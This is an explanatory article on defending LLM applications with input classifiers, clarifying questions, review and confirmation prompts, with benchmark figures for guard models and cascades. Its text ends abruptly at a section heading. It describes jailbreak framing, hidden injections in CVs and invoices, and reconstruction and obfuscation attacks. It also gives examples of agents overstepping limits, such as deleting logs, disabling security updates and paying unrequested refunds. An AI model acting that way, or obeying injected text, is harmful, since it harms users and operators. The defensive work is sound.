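# Input classification, clarifying questions and human confirmation as defences for LLM applications

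## What can go wrong with a request, and the four ways to respond

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large body of text to produce more text, one fragment at a time. Companies build applications on LLMs, such as customer-service assistants, tools that search a firm's documents, and agents that send email or move money. An application can run four kinds of check before the model answers a request or acts on it. It can use an input classifier, a program or model that labels or scores each incoming request, to decide whether to let the request through. It can also ask the user what they meant, send the request to a trained reviewer, or ask the user to approve a particular action before it runs. Each check works against only some problems, so a builder has to know who or what is causing the trouble.

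### The parts of an LLM application

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers questions from staff and customers, reads email and documents, issues refunds and changes account details. The main model writes the answers and chooses the actions. The company, called the operator, gives the model standing instructions, such as never to refund more than the customer paid. A user is an employee or customer who types a request. Retrieved content is whatever the system fetches to handle that request, such as an email, a contract or a web page. Tools are ordinary software that the model calls to carry out actions, such as paying a refund or editing an account.

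Suppose a customer writes that an order arrived broken and asks for the money back. The application combines the operator's instructions, the customer's message and the order record into one long text, the prompt. The main model reads the prompt and produces a call to the refund tool with an order number and an amount, and the tool issues the refund. A check can be placed on the request, before the main model sees it, or on the tool call, before the tool runs.

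Putting everything into one text is convenient, but it creates a security problem. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares LLMs with databases. A developer can pass a customer's text to a database in a way that prevents the database from ever running it as a command. An LLM offers no such guarantee, because it only predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to favour the operator's instructions, or mark which passages are data, but according to David C, these methods add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none.

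### Five problems, by who causes them

Some users want something harmful and ask for it directly. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent that installs software patches on a company's devices. A malicious insider tells it to apply the security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. Its permissions allow it to delete the logs, even though this user is not in the privileged IT group. At the invented company, a customer might claim a refund for a broken parcel that arrived intact. Such requests can look ordinary because the harm depends on a fact about the world, or about the user's authority, that the text does not contain.

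A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model break its operator's rules. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the user claims to be writing a spy thriller and asks for a document in which a disillusioned scientist lists accessible ways of making "disruptive materials". Harmful aims and jailbreaks often occur together, but a bored employee may try a jailbreak for fun, and a refund fraudster may never need one. The difference matters for an input classifier because people who write jailbreaks choose their wording to get past checks.

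Prompt injection uses text that diverts a model from its task, often hidden in a document, email or web page that the model reads. The attacker is usually someone other than the user. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks an LLM to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it for interview. Here the recruiter is the victim. Nasr and colleagues likewise distinguish jailbreaks, in which the user works against the model's designer, from injections, in which a third party works against the user. They add that jailbreaks are mostly used to get content that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, whereas injections tend to harm particular people by leaking their private data, deleting their files or sending email in their name. The company assistant would face an injection if a supplier's invoice contained an instruction in white type to change the bank details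 on an account.

An honest request can also do as much damage as an attack if the system misreads it. For example, an employee might write "close the Henderson account" when the company has two customers called Henderson, or when it has only one and the employee wants the assistant to settle the balance. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list misreading human intent as a common risk of agents, and attribute it to ambiguous or poorly defined tasks.

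Finally, even when the user is honest and the request is clear, a model may do more than anyone asked or reach the goal in a way nobody would have approved. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might switch off security updates because they force the system to restart. They call this specification gaming, meaning that the agent meets the goal as stated but defeats its purpose. In a simpler case, a customer asks whether an item qualifies for a refund, and the assistant pays the refund. An input classifier cannot catch this because nothing is wrong with the request, so the check has to happen at the tool call.

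### How current guidance classes these risks

Official and professional lists categorize the risks differently. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, released a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2026. Prompt injection ranks first, sensitive information disclosure second, and excessive agency third, up from sixth, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

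OWASP uses "prompt injection" more broadly than the definition above. According to a guide by the software vendor Respan, *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), the entry covers both direct injection, which the user types, and indirect injection, which arrives in outside content, and OWASP treats jailbreaking as a kind of direct injection. Anyone who designs checks from the list has to separate jailbreaking from indirect injection, because the user is the attacker in the first case and someone the system should protect in the second.

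Excessive agency is broader still, since it can include misread requests, injections and overreach. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the entry from the previous edition, defines it as the weakness that allows unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output to lead to damaging actions, whatever made the model go wrong. The usual root causes are tools with functions the application does not need, permissions that are too wide, and too much freedom to act without a check. OWASP's separate list for agents, from December 2025, also groups these problems together. In the summary given by TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, agents misuse tools because of "ambiguous prompts, over-privilege, or poisoned inputs". None of the ten LLM risks is specifically about users who openly ask for something harmful. The 2025 taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards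 and Technology comes closer to dividing problems by cause. According to the OECD's summary, it treats misuse violations separately from direct and indirect prompt injection.

The 2026 ranking also rests on more evidence than earlier ones, though less than it may seem. Respan reports that OWASP classified 6,639 real incidents and gave them a quarter of the weight, with the rest going to a vote of practitioners. On incident counts alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to teams defending heavily against injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may well be right, but the counts can't confirm it, because they would also be low if attacks were simply rare. The evidence for excessive agency is stronger, because both the vote and the incident data supported its inclusion.

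These lists help a company decide which weaknesses to fix. The right response to a particular request depends instead on whether the user is honest, because two of the four responses rely on the user's answer.

### The four responses

Most requests should pass. When one should not, the application can block it by refusing to answer or act. Blocking is quick, needs no staff, and suits cases where the system's confidence is fairly high. With an injection, it makes sense to block the document rather than the person. The assistant can discard the supplier's invoice and still help the employee who asked about it.

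The application can ask the user a clarifying question about what they want, or why they want it, before the system answers or acts. Asking "Which Henderson do you mean?" takes a few seconds and resolves the ambiguity. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends checking that the system has understood the user's intent before it acts, and a clarifying question is one obvious way to do this.

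It can send the request to review, where a trained person other than the user decides. The same guidance tells organisations to set up agents to stop and escalate to human reviewers by default when the situation is uncertain. It also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a human approves it. That rule would have stopped the insider with the firewall logs, provided the approver was someone other than the insider.

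The application can also show the user a confirmation prompt, which asks them to approve or reject a specific action before it runs. A clarifying question comes earlier, while the system is still working out what to do. OWASP gives the example of a personal assistant with access to a mailbox. A malicious email tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. If the user has to review every draft and press "send", they have a chance to notice. The government agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A model misled by an injection may also misjudge whether an action needs approval.

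| Problem | Block | Clarifying question | Review | User's confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User with harmful aims | Helps if the text shows the aim | Weak: the user can lie | Helps, above all if the reviewer can check facts | No help |
| Jailbreak | Helps if the classifier recognises it | Weak: the user can lie | Helps if something flags the request | No help |
| Injection in retrieved content | Helps, best aimed at the content | Weak: the user may not know the text is there | Helps if the reviewer sees the content | Helps if the user reads the prompt |
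| Honest but ambiguous request | Harms: it refuses legitimate work | Helps most | Slow: the reviewer may have to ask the user anyway | Helps if the prompt makes the misreading visible |
| Model does more than the user asked | Helps at the tool call, not at the request | Little help: the request was already clear | Helps for high-impact actions | Helps if the prompt describes the action fully |

The last column is split because a confirmation prompt only lets users check whether the action the system is about to take is the one they want. If the model has misread them, overreached or followed a stranger's instructions, an attentive user can notice and refuse. The prompt doesn't prevent harm that the user wants. The insider who asked the agent to clean up the firewall logs would approve a prompt that reads "Delete firewall logs?", although the prompt may leave a useful record for a later investigation.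 Confirmation fails in much the same way when a thief has taken over a customer's account, since a prompt in the same chat window goes to the thief. A rule that a human must approve high-impact actions is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which human.

Even a response that suits the problem leaves gaps. With tuned attacks, Nasr and colleagues got past most of the 12 defences they tested more than 90% of the time, and David C expects prompt injection to remain a residual risk that no product can remove. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's 2026 edition advises assuming that an attacker will eventually get instructions through to the model, and limiting in advance what the model may do and where its output may go. Ordinary software can enforce these limits. For example, a refund tool can reject any amount above the order's value, whatever the model requests. Some failures don't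 involve a request at all, so asking the customer a clarifying question would not help. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker compromises a scheduling component that a company has connected to its support agent. The agent relies on old authorisation decisions instead of checking each action afresh, so the attacker can use sensitive account-management functions. Poor separation between the company's agents then lets the attacker move on to the ones that handle billing and refunds.

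### Errors and thresholds

Any automatic check can flag a harmless request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). A classifier typically gives each request a score, say from 0 to 1. The operator picks a threshold, the score at which the system changes its response, for example from passing a request to reviewing it.

Suppose a company tests its classifier on 1,000 requests, 20 known to be harmful and 980 known to be harmless. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier flags 50 requests, 16 harmful and 34 harmless. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, 34 out of 980, or about 3.5%. The false negative rate, also called the miss rate, is the share of harmful requests that it lets through, 4 out of 20, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, 16 out of 50, or 32%.

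The false positive rate and precision both depend on the same 34 mistakes, but they give very different impressions. A manager who hears only that the false positive rate is 3.5% might expect the review queue to hold mostly real cases, when about two in three flags are false alarms.

Now the company raises the threshold to 0.8. The classifier flags only 20 requests, 12 harmful and 8 harmless. The false positive rate falls to 0.8% and precision rises to 60%, but the classifier now misses 8 of the 20 harmful requests, or 40%. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. How serious a mistake is depends on the response it leads to. A false positive takes a few seconds of a customer's time if the application asks a clarifying question, but it turns the customer away if the application blocks the request.

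### The company assistant's traffic

The invented company's assistant receives 100,000 requests a day, and 1 in 1,000 is hostile, which gives 100 hostile requests and 99,900 others. Both starting figures are made up for easy arithmetic, and a real company would have to estimate its own from reviewed samples of its traffic. "Hostile" here covers requests from users with harmful aims, jailbreaks, and requests that lead the assistant to read content containing an injection, even when the user is innocent. The 99,900 others include honest but ambiguous requests and clear requests on which the model does more than the user asked. Some of these will still need a question or a confirmation prompt, even though they contain no attack for a classifier to detect.

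The most cautious advice, from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The assistant already goes beyond this, because it can pay refunds and edit customers' accounts. A company that gives it these powers anyway is relying on its checks to limit the added risk, so it needs an accurate measure of how well they work. Overall accuracy is a poor measure because, with traffic like this, a classifier that passed every request would be right 99.9% of the time and catch none of the 100 attacks.

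## Defining the categories and building the input classifier

An input classifier sorts requests into categories, so its builder has to define the categories before choosing a model. The builder can write a blocklist of what the application must refuse, such as attempts to see another customer's data, or an allowlist of what the application is for, with everything else treated as out of scope. The company assistant's allowlist might cover users' questions about their own orders, refunds and accounts, and searches by staff of documents they have permission to open. A request for a cake recipe falls outside that allowlist, but a blocklist is unlikely to include it.

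### An allowlist compared with a blocklist

In October 2026, engineers at Uber published a direct comparison, *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026). They start from an agent's "functional boundary", which divides all possible requests into those the agent should handle and those it should reject. Nobody can list every sentence on either side, so they describe each side as a set of intents in plain language. An LLM drafts the list of allowed intents (the allowlist) by reading the agent's code, tools and instructions. The classifier then runs on live traffic without blocking anything, and the team adds the legitimate kinds of request the draft missed.

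The engineers tested five versions on 2,000 messages to and from four agents, one each for office email and files, Slack, banking and travel. About half the messages were legitimate. The rest were attacks or out-of-scope requests, such as a harmless flight booking request sent to the banking agent.

| What the classifier received | Attacks caught | Out-of-scope messages caught | Legitimate messages blocked |
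|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist, reworded after a study of its errors | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Blocklist | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Allowlist plus blocklist | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

The blocklist caught most attacks but let through 85% of the out-of-scope messages. Combining the two lists caught the most unwanted messages but blocked more than twice as many legitimate ones as the reworded allowlist. If the company assistant's 99,900 daily requests without an attack were all legitimate, the reworded allowlist would turn away about 3,600 of them and the combination about 8,200, and either number would be hard to accept. Uber reports that in production its classifier blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate requests and approves fewer than 2% of unwanted ones, presumably because ordinary traffic has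 fewer borderline cases than the test.

The test favours allowlists because its labels follow from the same allowlist that the classifier enforces, whereas the blocklist had to match labels based on a different list. The engineers also used errors from the test to reword the list, but when they reworded it using half of the messages and tested it on the other half, accuracy was still 96%. The case for an allowlist is therefore good when an agent has a narrow job.

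A general-purpose assistant has no narrow job, so its builders need to describe both restricted and permitted content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes safeguards for Anthropic's Claude models that use a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules naming both kinds of content. For chemical weapons, restricted content includes purifying restricted chemicals, while permitted content includes explaining household chemicals and high-school chemistry. Naming the permitted content proved essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

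The same idea applies to the wording of a single category. *AdaGuard* (2026) warns against bare rules such as "Block requests that include instructions for illegal activities." Its preferred version disallows step-by-step guidance for illegal acts, even when the user presents the request as fiction or teaching, but permits questions about the law, harm prevention and lawful professional work. For the company assistant, a rule against opening other people's accounts should allow support staff to open the accounts of customers they are helping.

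Labels should also match the responses that follow. The *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026), for example, helps scientists deposit protein structures in a public archive, and it uses an LLM to label each message on-topic or off-topic before searching its documents. On-topic messages include greetings and questions about data formats or validation reports, while off-topic messages include sales pitches and job applications. The company assistant needs a further label for hostile requests, because someone trying to read a stranger's account should not get the same polite redirection as a person who asks for a recipe. Retrieved documents also need to be classified, with a label of their own such as "contains instructions addressed to the assistant", because a classifier that reads only the employee's message would miss the hidden text in the supplier's invoice.

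People may disagree about the labels even after all this. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had annotators judge prompts that were hard for an earlier classifier. The annotators' agreement on whether a prompt was harmful was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their labels matched those in the original dataset only 72% of the time. A company can find such disagreements cheaply by having two people label the same few hundred requests before anyone trains or buys a classifier.

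### Rules, embeddings and small encoders

The simplest classifier is a set of rules that searches the raw text for fixed patterns, such as a phrase or a stretch of encoded text, and returns a match or no match. Such rules run very quickly. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter in which the pattern checks that find and decode disguised text add less than 0.1 milliseconds (ms) per request.

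Rules that look for listed phrases can miss a reworded attack and can flag a harmless request that contains one of the phrases. *JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025) gives the example of a request for help with a class assignment on translating a historical novel. The request ends by telling the model to let it override all previous requests, and a widely used test set labels it a jailbreak. Rules work better for requirements that can be stated exactly, such as a maximum length.

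An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Ahmed and colleagues use a small language model to turn each request into an embedding of 384 numbers, *x*. In the simplest version of the next step, a classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results and a constant to get a raw score, *z* = *w*·*x* + *b*. It converts the score to a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), and flags the request if *p* is at least 0.25. The system caught 95.9% of harmful prompts in the researchers' own test and took 37.6 ms from start to finish. Another design, embedding retrieval, uses stored examples instead of these learned weights. It finds the examples whose embeddings are closest to the request's and copies their label.

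Both designs take little compute to run, but they have difficulty detecting harmful requests that resemble harmless ones. Encoded text appears benign when embedded, so Ahmed and colleagues decode it first. Attacks that place a harmful request inside a harmless-looking template scored so low that the researchers had to lower the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 to catch them, which probably increased false positives.

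A small fine-tuned encoder is a language model that developers have retrained for this one task. It reads the request and returns a score for each label. Datta and Rajasekar's models have about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and run quickly on ordinary processors. They give separate scores for jailbreaks and prompt injections, which the company assistant needs to handle differently.

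Encoders typically fail by learning trigger words from their training examples and then flagging harmless text that contains them. *Semalith v1.4* (2026), the developer's report on one such encoder, criticises a much larger model, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3, for flagging 55% of 532 harmless items, but Semalith itself flagged 47% of them. A company that relied on either model's overall score might learn about these false positives only from its customers.

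### Guard models

A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to check whether text breaks a safety policy. Its input is the request, usually with a list of harm categories, and its output is a short verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", sometimes with the category. Guard models generally use context better than small encoders, but they cost more to run and usually need specialised chips.

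*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 of them using F1, which combines precision (*P*) with the share of harmful requests caught (*R*): F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). A perfect score is 100%, and the example classifier, with 32% precision and an 80% catch rate, would score about 46%. On prompts, PolyGuard 8B scored 91%, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B 88%, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard 87% and Meta's Llama Guard 4 67%. Size mattered less than one might expect, as the smallest YuFeng-XGuard model, with 0.6 billion parameters, matched the 8-billion-parameter version at 88%.

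These scores may overstate how well the models perform. Wu and colleagues took their harmful prompts from a purpose-built test set and their harmless ones from real conversations, so a guard could raise its score by detecting the difference in style. Harmful prompts also made up 57% of the total, far more than any ordinary company would receive, which raises precision.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) includes a harder test that pairs harmful and harmless Russian prompts on the same subject, such as drugs and pharmacology. Qwen3Guard 8B flagged 3% of the harmless prompts and missed 8% of the harmful ones. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety flagged 9% and missed 10%, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 7% and missed 38%. When the researchers disguised the spelling or formatting, Qwen3Guard missed 15% of the harmful prompts, and Llama Guard 4 flagged 24% of the harmless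 ones. These models compete with the researchers' own guard, so a buyer should repeat the comparison.

Median delays in that test ranged from 14 to 243 ms across 15 guards. Nemotron 3.5 took 55 ms and Qwen3Guard 8B took 153 ms. These figures are of little use outside the run that produced them. Oblakov and colleagues measured 63 ms for Llama Guard 3 8B, but *RealGuard* (2026) reports 29 ms, and changing the server settings more than doubled HiveTraceGuard-Pro's delay. Guards that write out their reasoning are much slower. *RealGuard* reports a delay of 792 ms for one such guard, against 57 ms for its own model, which reasons internally without writing the steps down.

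The most familiar failure is flagging harmless prompts, such as "how to kill a mosquito", because they contain alarming words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that WildGuard, an earlier guard model, passed only 77% of such prompts. Llama Guard 3 and 4 passed 95% and 93%, but did worse than other guards on tests that mixed harmful and harmless prompts.

A bigger problem for the company assistant is that most guards have fixed categories covering general harms, and a dishonest refund claim fits none of them. Oblakov and colleagues list a few newer guards, including YuFeng-XGuard and SingGuard, that can accept the operator's own policy at run time. These would suit the company better.

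### What training on intent adds

A guard that reacts to wording can miss the user's goal. Ferrao and colleagues tested whether classifiers improve when they must state that goal correctly before giving a verdict. Their annotators labelled 1,275 difficult prompts and wrote a one-sentence description of the intent behind each, inferred from the text alone.

The researchers then trained a small general model, Llama 3.1 8B, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. They rewarded one version for giving the right label in the right format. The other also had to state an intent that a judging model rated as faithful to the human one. Both versions wrote an intent before their verdict, so the comparison isolates the effect of rewarding an accurate intent. Average F1 across five public test sets was 0.818 for the first version and 0.836 for the second. The best dedicated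 guard scored 0.809, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the task, scored 0.815.

That is a modest improvement, and other guards still scored higher on three of the five test sets. A different method, which trained the model to prefer correct intents over wrong guesses, was less dependable. The selected model scored 0.812, but the average over ten sets of wrong guesses was 0.795, barely above the 0.792 from ordinary training. The extra reasoning also makes the model slower. The best version took about 25 ms per prompt, compared with 5 ms for the ordinary one, although both are fast for guard models.

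All the methods still struggled with requests that have both good and bad uses, deceptive framing, and harmless prompts full of alarming words. The classifier also only infers intent from the text, so it would not detect a customer who lies about a broken parcel.

### Prompted general models

A general model can act as a classifier without extra training. The application sends it the request and the written policy, and prompts it to decide whether to allow or block the request. Uber chose this design after considering four candidates.

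Embedding retrieval was the fastest, but it requires maintaining a library of examples for every agent, and it handled unfamiliar requests poorly. A fine-tuned classifier did well on the agents it was trained for but worse on new ones, and would need retraining whenever an agent's job changed. A hybrid used embeddings for clear cases and an LLM for the rest. Pal and colleagues rated it as accurate as an LLM alone, but it meant running two systems. With the LLM alone, changing the policy only requires editing the text. Their paper rates the four designs only as low, medium or high, so the choice is based more on their engineering judgement than on published measurements.

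Uber accepted weaker security in exchange for speed when it chose a model. It wanted an answer within 100 ms, and models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic could not meet that consistently because of network and serving delays. The smallest model Uber ran on its own servers took 81 ms but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests. Uber selected Qwen3-30B-A3B, which approved 99% to 100% of them at a median of 95 ms but also approved 15% of generic attacks. A closely related model approved only 7% of those attacks but took 150 ms.

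Uber later made the calls much faster. About 93% of each prompt is the same policy text, so the servers can process it once and reuse the result. The model also writes only one token (a fragment of text) as its verdict. In load tests on one chip, the median delay fell to between 19 and 25 ms. To keep the delay that low, Uber rejects any prompt over 4,096 tokens, about 2% of its traffic. The company assistant would have to handle long requests differently, because its employees paste in whole contracts. Uber's classifier also judges each message without the earlier conversation and does not check the agent's intermediate actions.

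Prompted models have trouble telling legitimate requests from harmful ones when the two look alike. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested how well a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash detects requests for help with cyberattacks. The model missed 9% of short attack requests and flagged 14% of harmless security questions chosen to resemble attacks. Eight other prompts were not much better, so better wording alone may not solve the problem.

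### Probes on the main model

A language model produces long lists of internal numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. It multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Since the main model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no cost or delay. Kramár and colleagues put its cost at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of asking an LLM. Researchers report on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that a linear probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size.

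The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores, which works badly on long inputs. Suppose 50 tokens of a harmful request score +4 each and all other tokens score −1, with zero as the threshold. In a 100-token message, the average is +1.5 and the probe flags it. If the same request sits in a 10,000-token document, the average is about −0.98 and the probe lets it through. Kramár and colleagues found that their averaging probe missed 99% of attacks in long inputs.

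Looking only for the highest-scoring tokens can cause the opposite problem, and one such probe flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. Averaging the scores over ten tokens at a time and taking the highest average worked better. That probe missed 3% of attacks in long inputs and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. A probe requires access to the main model's activations, which a company that rents a model through an ordinary web interface does not have.

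| Classifier | Input | Output | Cost and delay | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Raw text | Match or no match | Almost free; under 0.1 ms for the pattern checks of Ahmed and colleagues | Misses rewording; flags harmless uses of a phrase |
| Embeddings | Numbers that represent the text's meaning | Probability, or the label of similar examples | Cheap; about 38 ms for Ahmed and colleagues | Misses attacks that resemble harmless text |
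| Small fine-tuned encoder | Full text, up to a length limit | Score for each label | Cheap; fast on ordinary processors | Learns trigger words; needs retraining for new labels |
| Guard model | Text and harm categories | Verdict, sometimes a category | Moderate; 14 to 243 ms for Oblakov and colleagues | Overreacts to alarming words; categories may not fit |
| Prompted general model | Text and the operator's policy | Allow or block | Highest; 95 ms for Uber before its later speed-ups | Confuses legitimate and harmful work that look alike |
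| Linear probe | Activations of the main model | Score | Almost free; negligible delay | Misses patterns unlike its training data, such as long inputs |

### Combining classifiers in a cascade

An operator can combine classifiers in a cascade, where a first check that uses little compute screens every input and passes only suspicious ones to a second check that uses more. The first check can raise many false alarms, because the second clears most of them before any user notices. But the first check must have few misses, because the cascade doesn't check the inputs it lets through again.

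Suppose the company puts a small encoder in front of a prompted LLM that costs 20 times as much per request. These figures and the company's traffic are invented. The encoder flags 95 of the 100 hostile requests and 10% of the others, so 10,085 requests reach the LLM. The total cost is about 15% of the cost if the LLM processed every request. If the LLM then flags 80% of the hostile requests that reach it, the cascade catches 76 of the 100, and a better LLM could raise that to at most 95 because the other five never reach it.

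Kramár and colleagues built a variant in which the cheap check can also make a final decision. Their probe passes requests that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the uncertain ones in between to Gemini. The probe sent about 8% of requests to Gemini, and the combination made slightly fewer errors than Gemini alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so the evidence is stronger for the saving than for the gain in accuracy.

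### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has published the fullest account of a cascade in use. Its first Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025, had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. To train them, Sharma and colleagues had an LLM write examples for each category in the constitution, then translated, paraphrased and disguised the examples to add variety. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that these first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

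*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got through in further testing. In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a harmful request into fragments, scatters them through harmless material and has the model reassemble them. An input classifier may miss the request because it is not yet in one piece. In an obfuscation attack, the model answers in coded language. The output classifier receives only the answer, which looks harmless without the request that explains the code. These attacks make the model less capable, with accuracy on difficult science questions falling from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. But the difference between the two suggests that attackers might find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

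The researchers replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. It checks the request first, then checks again after each batch of tokens the model writes. Fragments are easier to spot once the model starts to put them together, and coded language is easier to recognise next to the request that set up the code.

Anthropic measured the improvement by red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Participants in a bounty programme tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

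| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production version, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

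The exchange classifier halved the rate of vulnerabilities but cost 50% more than the previous system, so the researchers turned it into a cascade. A smaller exchange classifier, about a third of the size and cost, screened everything and sent roughly 10% of traffic to the full one. This and other efficiency improvements cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. By these figures, the cascade alone would cost 43% as much as running the full classifier on all traffic, and screening would account for 77% of the cascade's cost.

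The production version therefore screens traffic with a linear probe, which adds almost no compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. Averaging helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. The final system uses about 1/40 of the compute of the single exchange classifier and about 1/29 of the compute of the previous generation. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

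In a month-long trial on production traffic, starting in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the last-generation system refused only 0.073%, so the like-for-like fall in refusals is about a third. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

The security results are encouraging but rest on very few successful attacks. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, participants found one high-risk vulnerability in the production system and no universal jailbreak (a strategy that works on most questions in a field). At the two-stage version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 1.7 vulnerabilities, so finding one does not show that the production version is safer than the two-stage version. There is stronger evidence that all three newer designs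 improve on the last generation.

Bounty hunters are also not the most capable attackers. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A later automated attack defeated classifiers that had resisted human red-teamers, according to *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026).

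The tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content, where a permitted question and a forbidden one usually differ in the text. A fraudulent refund request often reads just like an honest one. The company could still use the design by writing its own categories, checking answers together with requests, and replacing the probe with a small encoder. It should not copy Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05%, which would flag only 50 of its 100,000 daily requests. Since 100 of those requests are hostile, at least half of the hostile ones would get through even if every flag were correct.

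## Setting the thresholds for passing, asking, reviewing and blocking

An operator who sets thresholds from test results can easily choose badly, because hostile requests are far rarer in real traffic than in most tests.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose the company's classifier catches 90% of hostile requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Each day, it flags 90 of the 100 hostile requests and 999 of the 99,900 others. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are correct, a precision of about 8%.

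In general, if *π* is the share of requests that are hostile, *t* the share of hostile requests that the classifier catches, and *f* its false positive rate, then its precision is *πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*). On a test set where half the requests are hostile, the same classifier would have a precision of 99%.

If the company could cut the false positive rate to 0.1% and still catch 90 attacks, it would have about 100 false alarms and precision would rise to about 47%. Reaching 90% precision would take a false positive rate of 0.01%. In practice, the company would also catch fewer attacks if it raised the threshold that far.

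### Why a good average can hide a poor result

Researchers often summarise a classifier's performance by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A classifier can have a high ROC-AUC and still be useless at a strict threshold. Suppose 2% of harmless requests score above every harmful one, and the other 98% score below every harmful one. The ROC-AUC is 98%, but any threshold that flags at most 1% of harmless requests is higher than every harmful request's score, so the classifier catches none of the harmful requests.

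Guard models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict can also miss most unsafe text when few false positives are allowed. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 8B to judge safety this way and averaged its results over nine test datasets. At the default threshold of 0.5, the model caught 76.9% of unsafe text but also flagged 15.3% of safe text. With the threshold tightened to allow only 1% false positives, it caught 13.8% of unsafe text. Without the reasoning, it caught 40.0% at the same false positive rate, although its overall accuracy was lower.

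The reasoning pushed scores towards 0 or 1. In one example, the model first gave a safe message a 9% chance of being unsafe, then raised that to 99% as it reasoned. Once wrong verdicts have the same extreme scores as correct ones, no threshold can separate them. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that a guard with 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1 kept only about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful items caught) at a 1% false positive rate.

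Chegini and colleagues recovered much of the loss by combining the scores from the two modes. They also found that taking the score from the probabilities the model assigns to its label words worked much better than asking the model to state its confidence in writing, which caught nothing on several datasets at a 1% false positive rate. Ferrao and colleagues measured the improvement from training on intent in F1, so a company would need to measure that model again at its own threshold.

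### Detection on unfamiliar traffic

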